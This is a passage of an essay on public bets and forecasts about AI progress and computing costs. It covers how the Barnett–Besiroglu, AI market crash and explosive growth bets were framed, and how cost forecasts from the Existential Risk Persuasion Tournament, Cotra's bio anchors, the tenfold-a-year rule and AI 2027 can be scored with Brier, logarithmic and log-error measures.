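The last event required a rule for pricing computation. The judge would take the lowest recent price from Google, Microsoft and Amazon, in 2022 dollars. If the training run had finished more than two years earlier, the judge would adjust its cost for the fall in computing prices since then, using either a credible estimate or 30% a year, whichever favoured the taker. A run from three years ago that would cost $400 million at current prices would therefore count as $400 million ÷ 0.7³, or about $1.17 billion. During a shortage like that of 2026, the fixed 30% could adjust for a price fall that never happened. When Britain announced a £900 million supercomputer, one reader thought it might satisfy the condition, and Barnett had to explain that the $1 billion threshold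 referred to the cost of one training run, not the machine.

The offer was an even bet for the start of 2026, or 3 to 1 in Barnett and Besiroglu's favour for the start of 2030. A taker therefore needed to think that at least two of the events had more than a 50% chance of happening by 2026, or more than a 75% chance by 2030. Critics pointed out that someone could put the chance of dangerous AI at 30% and still reasonably refuse the bet. Barnett answered that the events fell well short of AGI, so such a person should consider them much more likely than 30%.

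Requiring two events out of seven also made the odds hard to judge. If each event has a 20% chance and they are independent, the chance that at least two happen is 42%. If they all happen together or not at all, the chance is 20%.

Two people accepted. Tomás B. staked $500 against $500 on the 2026 version, and Nathan Helm-Burger staked $1,500 against $500 on the 2030 version. Barnett thought he would probably lose the second bet, but he took it because any chance of winning above 25% gave him an expected profit. Another reader was willing to bet on the 2030 version if a deliberate slowdown by the major AI companies would cancel the bet. Someone then asked whether OpenAI's months of testing before it released GPT-4 would count as a deliberate slowdown, and the reader wasn't sure.

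Barnett conceded in March 2023 and Besiroglu in December 2023, years before either deadline. Barnett thought he would very probably lose, not that he already had. The concessions therefore show how their expectations changed, but don't establish that two of the events had happened by then.

In a retrospective, Barnett blamed most of his mistake on the milestones. He had relied on other people's descriptions of MATH as difficult, but when he looked at the problems himself, he estimated that about 80% needed only routine calculation. Programs could pass the APPS tests without being correct. Training computation had been doubling every six months, and continuing that trend for another three and a half years would easily have met the computing condition. He still thought he had been right about the dishwashing robot.

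Losing the bet led him to move his median date for AI that radically transforms human life from about 2070 to 2047. This was a smaller change than some readers expected, because he still thought there would be a long gap between good test results and large effects on the economy.

### Bets from 2025 and 2026

In 2025 Remmelt and Marcus, two users of the Effective Altruism Forum, bet on whether the AI market would crash by the end of 2026 (*Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*). Remmelt pays $5,000 if it doesn't, and Marcus pays $25,000 if it does. They define a crash as at least two of these three things happening: OpenAI's revenue for 2025 or 2026 falls below $1.6 billion, Anthropic's falls below $400 million, or Nvidia's data-centre revenue falls below $8.5 billion in any quarter.

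The bet breaks even if the chance of a crash is 16.7%. Remmelt put the chance at about 25% and Marcus at about 4%, so Remmelt expected to gain $2,500 and Marcus $3,800. Remmelt later lowered his estimate to 12.5%, which gives him an expected loss of $1,250. He also saw the bet as a hedge, since he planned to spend any winnings on organising people to resist weakened AI companies.

The criteria fit Remmelt's prediction badly. He thought investors would most plausibly retreat while customers kept their subscriptions, which could happen without revenue falling below any of the limits. He had suggested measures of investment, but Marcus wanted to exclude declines caused by interest rates or the wider economy, and they compromised on revenue. Revenue also doesn't measure AI prices, since it doubles if prices fall tenfold and customers use twenty times as much.

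A larger bet, from August 2026, concerns economic growth. According to *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen staked $60,000 in total against $240,000 from Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho. MacAskill's side wins if, by the end of 2033, American output per person, adjusted for inflation, rises at least 15% above its previous peak within a year. The bettors measure from the peak to exclude recoveries from recessions. If output fell 14% and then fully recovered, it would grow 16% from its low point without exceeding its previous peak.

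The agreement names the government data series, counts only humans in the population, and adjusts the stakes for inflation. If growth is between 14.5% and 15.5%, the bettors wait for the government's third estimate, and later revisions can't reopen the bet. The bettors rely on their reputations instead of depositing the money. The weakest clause leaves the choice of a neutral arbiter until later, when the two sides may find it hardest to agree on one.

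The 4-to-1 odds imply a break-even chance of 20%, but only if money is equally valuable in both outcomes. If such fast growth made a dollar half as valuable to MacAskill's side, they would need to think that growth had a 33% chance of happening to break even. Adjusting for inflation doesn't solve this, since people can value extra money less because they are much richer.

| Bet | What has to happen | How the bettors decide | Break-even chance | How it can miss the disagreement |
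|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barnett and Besiroglu, 2026 version | Two of seven technical events | Public documents, and a formula for computing costs | 50% | AI passes easy tests but changes little else |
| Remmelt and Marcus | Two of three revenue figures fall below set limits | Company revenue | 16.7% | Investment collapses while customers keep paying |
| *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* | Output per person rises 15% above its earlier peak | Official statistics, then an arbiter | 20% | AI gets much cheaper but other limits hold back growth |

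None of these is a bet on how fast AI gets cheaper, and a search for a settled bet of that kind found none. The milestone for cost per question at a fixed score could supply one:

> Each party stakes $1,000 in December 2026 dollars. The party forecasting the faster fall wins if the cost falls at least 69-fold by the fourth quarter of 2028, as measured under the milestone's rules. The loser pays by 31 March 2029. A person named at the start settles disputes and repeats the calculation if Epoch AI stops publishing. Neither party may sell or subsidise a model that affects the result.

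The two forecasters gave this milestone chances of 24% and 76%, so each expects to gain $520 on average from a $1,000 bet at even odds. If they don't trust each other to pay, they can deposit their stakes. Each would then expect to get back $1,520, compared with about $1,116 from investing the $1,000 at 5% until the end of March 2029.

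## Scoring cost forecasts that have come due

Few people have bet on how fast AI gets cheaper, but several published forecasts of computing and AI prices have now come due. They take different forms, and each form needs its own scoring method.

### Scoring probabilities

Two rules are standard for forecasts of yes-or-no events:

> Brier score = (probability given to the event − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't
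>
> logarithmic score = −ln(probability given to what happened)

Lower Brier and logarithmic scores are better. Suppose one forecaster gives a 76% chance that a price will reach a milestone, another gives 24%, and the price reaches it. Their Brier scores are 0.06 and 0.58, and their logarithmic scores are 0.27 and 1.43. The logarithmic scores differ by 1.15, which is the natural log of the likelihood ratio (76/24, or about 3.2), so the difference measures how strongly the outcome favors the first forecaster over the second.

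Under both rules, forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they actually believe. Someone who thinks an event has a 75% chance expects a Brier score of 0.19 if they say 75%, 0.21 if they say 60% and 0.25 if they say 100%. The rules differ most in how they treat overconfidence. If an event happens, a forecaster who gave it a 1% chance and one who gave it 0.01% get almost the same Brier score, 0.98 and 1.00, but their logarithmic scores are 4.6 and 9.2.

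In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 superforecasters and experts for forecasts on 172 questions, of which 38 now have answers. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. According to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and experts on AI 8.6%. Both did badly, with Brier scores of 0.95 and 0.84, but the likelihood ratio is 3.7 to 1 in the experts' favour.

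The experts also gave higher probabilities to what happened on three other AI benchmarks. Multiplying the four ratios gives 65 to 1, which overstates the evidence because the same fast progress decided all four questions. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple formulas, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of their forecasts did better but still didn't beat the trend formula. Anyone scoring a price forecast should therefore score a simple trend extrapolation too.

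### Scoring quantities

A forecast of a price needs a measure of distance:

> error in log points = ln(outcome ÷ forecast)

With this measure, a forecast that is twice the outcome and one that is half the outcome are equally wrong. In the tournament, superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts on the subject expected $3.50. It cost $7.50, so the superforecasters missed by 0.51 log points and the experts by 0.76. Both groups overestimated progress on hydrogen, though they had underestimated it on AI.

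The other test is whether the outcome fell inside the stated range. A 90% range should miss the outcome one time in ten, so a single miss proves little unless the outcome is far outside the range. An outcome can also fall inside a range just because the range is very wide, so both tests are needed.

Forecasters on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, clearly failed on a question about graphics processors, *What will be the average top price performance*. For one date, their median forecast was 68 points of graphics performance per dollar, and they gave a 2% chance of a result below 40. The result was below 40, at least 0.53 log points below the median. The community's forecast scored worse than one that spread probability evenly over the possible range, but better than the average member's.

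### The price of computation at the end of 2024

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, needed a price of computation for her 2020 report on when developers could afford to train transformative AI. The tournament asked for a similar price two years later. Rose Hadshar, who worked with the Forecasting Research Institute, converted the tournament's answers into FLOP per dollar and compared the two. Hadshar, in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, gives these figures:

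| Forecast | For | FLOP per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 2020 | 2025 | 4.0 × 10¹⁷ |
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | End of 2024 | 7 × 10¹⁷ (3.6 × 10¹⁷ to 1.5 × 10¹⁸) |
| Cotra, 2022 update | 2025 | 3.8 × 10¹⁸ |

The tournament's range runs from the median of the forecasters' 5th percentiles to the median of their 95th percentiles, so it is roughly a 90% range.

The best available figure for the outcome is a 2023 estimate by Epoch AI, which put the most cost-effective GPU at 4.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar. Hadshar's *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model?* extends this to 6.0 × 10¹⁸ for 2025, using a trend of 26% growth a year. That extension is a forecast, but the tournament's median was too low even by the 2023 estimate, which is six times what the superforecasters expected for the end of 2024 and nearly three times the top of their range.

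Hadshar concluded in 2023 that Cotra's updated figure was bound to be more accurate than the tournament's. The best available price had already passed both forecasts, so unless it got worse, the higher forecast had to be closer. Cotra's original figure was even lower than the tournament's and misses Epoch AI's estimate by a factor of 10.5.

Cotra raised her forecast of computing per dollar 9.5-fold between 2020 and 2022 without assuming a faster trend. Her 2020 forecast used the V100, an Nvidia chip from 2018 whose successor did two to three times as much work per dollar. It also used public rental rates, although large companies pay a third to a half as much, and assumed that chips run at a third of their peak speed, when about half had become realistic. Together, these corrections raise the forecast 6- to 13.5-fold.

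Many of the tournament's forecasters made the first kind of error. According to the teams' notes, most relied on an outdated Wikipedia table linked from the question, and so predicted future prices worse than those already available. On one team, five of eight forecasters used faulty data. They would have done better by taking an up-to-date price and assuming it wouldn't change.

### What counts as the lowest price

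Forecasters in the tournament had to predict the lowest price, in 2021 dollars, of a billion operations per second on a widely used processor, using the chip's retail price at release. Cotra wanted the price a large AI company would pay for completed computation. Hadshar thinks discounts for large buyers explain most of the gap between the two prices. On a log scale, a two- to threefold discount accounts for about 40–65% of it.

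The table scores the tournament's median and Cotra's 2022 update against several definitions. The last three rows come from the earlier calculations for Nvidia's H100 at 40% of peak speed.

| What the buyer pays for | FLOP per dollar | Tournament | Cotra, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best GPU in 2023, Epoch AI | 4.2 × 10¹⁸ | 6.0-fold too low | 1.1-fold too low |
| The same, extended to 2025 | 6.0 × 10¹⁸ | 8.5-fold too low | 1.6-fold too low |
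| An H100 kept for five years | 1.9 × 10¹⁸ | 2.7-fold too low | 2.0-fold too high |
| An H100 kept for three years | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ | 1.7-fold too low | 3.2-fold too high |
| An H100 rented at $2.74 an hour | 0.52 × 10¹⁸ | 1.3-fold too high | 7.3-fold too high |

The tournament's forecast is closer in the last two rows, and its range contains the result in both. Neither row resolves the question fairly, since the question was about retail prices and the rent comes from a shortage two years later. But they show that the choice of definition can change which forecast is more accurate. An H100 at 40% of peak does about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in an hour, so the tournament's median corresponds to a rent of about $2.00 an hour and Cotra's update to about 37 cents. A customer who rents chips by the hour would have budgeted better with the tournament's median, even though it was a much worse forecast of the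 best chip's price-performance.

This kind of confusion isn't new. AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasting, once estimated that the lowest prices it knew of were between 3 cents and $3 per billion operations per second. Two years earlier it had estimated about $3 for GPUs, 10 to 100 times its newer estimate. It attributed the difference to error and noise because chips hadn't improved nearly that much. An H100 at $30,000 also costs 3 cents per billion 16-bit operations per second, so comparing it with the low end of the old range would suggest that years of chip development hadn't lowered the price of computing.

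Sometimes a vague definition prevents scoring. In Metaculus' *What will be the lowest tabulated cost of a teraflop*, 47 people forecast the lowest listed cost of a trillion operations per second in 2018. Their median forecast was $26.50, but Metaculus resolved the question as ambiguous.

### Rates and totals that cannot be scored yet

The forecasts of how fast hardware prices will fall have not yet come due. Cotra expected the price of computation to halve every 2.5 years from 2025. The tournament's figures for 2024 and 2050 imply a halving every 4.1 years. Over 25 years, prices would fall about 1,000-fold at the first rate and about 70-fold at the second. Cotra wrote that her hardware forecasts were the ones "most likely to be knowably mistaken", and she had less confidence in them for the years after 2040.

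A rate inferred from forecasts for two distant dates is a poor substitute for the forecasts in between. One reader of Hadshar's comparison took the tournament's high forecast for spending on the largest training run, $70 million in 2024, and applied the inferred doubling time of more than six years. This gave $140 million for 2032, which the reader called baffling. The tournament's actual high forecast for 2030 was $250 million. The reader corrected the figure but still thought it far too low, since Epoch AI estimated that GPT-4 had cost $50 million to train in 2022. That estimate already exceeded the tournament's median forecast of $35 million for 2024.

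A forecast can also get one price right and still get the total wrong. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports that John Crox checked forecasts by Cotra and Tom Davidson against Epoch AI's data in 2025 and found that both had underestimated the yearly growth of effective compute. Cotra expected algorithmic progress to halve the computation needed for a given result every 2 to 3.5 years, and the tournament's answers imply a halving every 1.6 years. Epoch AI's estimate from past data was nine months.

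### The tenfold-a-year rule

In November 2024, Appenzeller wrote that the cost of a language model of equivalent performance was falling tenfold every year. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, stated the same rule in 2025. Neither is neutral, because Appenzeller's employer, Andreessen Horowitz, invests in technology companies, and OpenAI sells AI. Both companies gain if customers start building products that will make money only at next year's prices. Appenzeller published the method, though, so others can test it.

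For each month, Appenzeller found the cheapest model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta with at least a given MMLU score. The price fell a thousandfold at GPT-3's score of 42, and 62-fold at a score of 83 in about 20 months after GPT-4's release. The second fall is about 12-fold a year, so a rate of tenfold a year described both series well. Appenzeller warned that the decline might slow.

Whether Appenzeller's rule of a tenfold fall each year held afterwards depends on the measure. Zhu's series for the cheapest model above a fixed capability is the closest match, since it also uses token prices and begins in January 2025, after Appenzeller wrote. Over the 18 months to July 2026, the rule implies a 32-fold fall, while Zhu's rates of 1.6-fold and 2.3-fold a year imply falls of 2-fold and 3.5-fold. The rule therefore overestimated the fall by 2.7 and 2.2 log points, respectively.

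The rule did much better against two studies, one by Gundlach and colleagues and one by Emberson and Roodman, which found that the cost per question fell 5- to 13-fold a year. Both are weaker tests than Zhu's, because they include months before Appenzeller wrote and count savings from using fewer tokens, which the rule didn't claim to cover.

Prices fall fastest just after AI first reaches a performance level, so a rule fitted to average declines will probably underestimate the early falls and overestimate the later ones.

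Neither Appenzeller nor Altman attached a range to the rule, so it can't be scored on one. With the same error as the price milestones, 0.9 log points after one year, its 80% range after 18 months would have run from about 8-fold to 130-fold. Both of Zhu's results fall outside that range, while a steady 13-fold a year, or 47-fold in total, falls inside. Tenfold a year remains a usable central guess for the cost per question at a recently reached level, but a poor one for token prices in general.

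### Grading a whole scenario

Some forecasts consist of dozens of linked predictions. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, describes in short steps how AI develops into systems that surpass people. When the group graded its predictions for 2025, it combined many outcomes into a single measure of pace and concluded that AI was progressing at about 65% of the scenario's speed. It later revised this to "more like 75%".

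A pace compares the progress that happened with the progress the scenario called for:

> pace = scenario time covered ÷ real time elapsed

At a pace of 65%, a year of real progress covers a little under eight months of the scenario. A price forecast to fall tenfold would instead fall by a factor of 10 to the power 0.65, or about 4.5. This score is useful because it puts test results, revenue and computing power on one scale and offers a way to adjust the rest of the forecast. If every step takes 1/0.65 times as long, an event two years into the scenario happens after about three years.

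Very different results can produce the same average pace. If one quantity moves at 130% of the forecast pace and another doesn't move at all, the average is 65%, the same as if both had moved at 65%, but a forecaster should react differently in the two cases. The average also depends on how many predictions of each kind the graders include and how much weight they give each, and here the graders were scoring their own scenario. Stretching the remaining dates assumes that the same lag will persist, although the scenario expects progress to accelerate once AI does much of the research. If that feedback is weaker than assumed, the pace relative to the forecast will drop in later years.

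The result also provides little evidence about prices. Most of the scenario's numbers for computation are amounts, such as the FLOP used in training runs, the chips in data centres and the money companies spend on them. A company can meet such a forecast by spending more, even if computation gets no cheaper. The grades for 2025 don't cover the scenario's clearest price prediction, which is for late 2026, when its fictional leading company releases a small model that costs a tenth as much as the main one.

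### What to change after a miss

A forecaster should check the definition and the starting value first, because errors there can look like errors in the rate. The tournament's superforecasters last updated their forecasts about two years and two months before the end of 2024. For the trend alone to explain their sixfold miss, hardware would have had to improve 2.3 times as fast each year as they expected, far outside the historical record. Outdated prices explain the miss much better. The right correction is to raise the starting value and leave the yearly rate alone, as Cotra did in 2022.

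If the starting value was right, the miss may come from the rate or from ordinary noise. How much to change the rate depends on how certain the forecaster was of it:

> change in log rate = miss × *v* ÷ (*v* + *K*²)

Here *v* is the variance of the forecaster's uncertainty about the yearly rate, *K* is the standard deviation of one year's shock, and the miss is in log points after one year. If the forecast was a tenfold fall in price, the price fell threefold, and *K* is 0.9, the miss is 1.2 log points. A forecaster whose uncertainty about the rate had a standard deviation of 0.5 should lower the estimated rate from tenfold to 7.5-fold a year. One who had little evidence for the rate, with a standard deviation of 1.5, should lower the estimate to about 4-fold.

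Even the first forecaster has to raise the whole forecast path by more than this small change suggests. If price shocks are permanent, the next forecast starts from the actual price, which is 3.3 times the expected one.

The error range needs changing when misses are too large too often. To check, a forecaster can divide each miss by the standard deviation stated beforehand, square the results and average them. The average should be near 1. If it is 4 over a dozen reasonably independent forecasts, the ranges should be twice as wide. One or two forecasts are too few to judge the range by, unless a miss is extreme. The tournament's range implies a standard deviation of about 0.46 log points on the upper side, so Epoch AI's 2023 figure was almost four standard deviations above the median. Forecasters could have looked up the current price, so they should have corrected the old starting value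 instead of widening the range around it. But those who couldn't settle which price the question meant should have widened their range to reflect that doubt.
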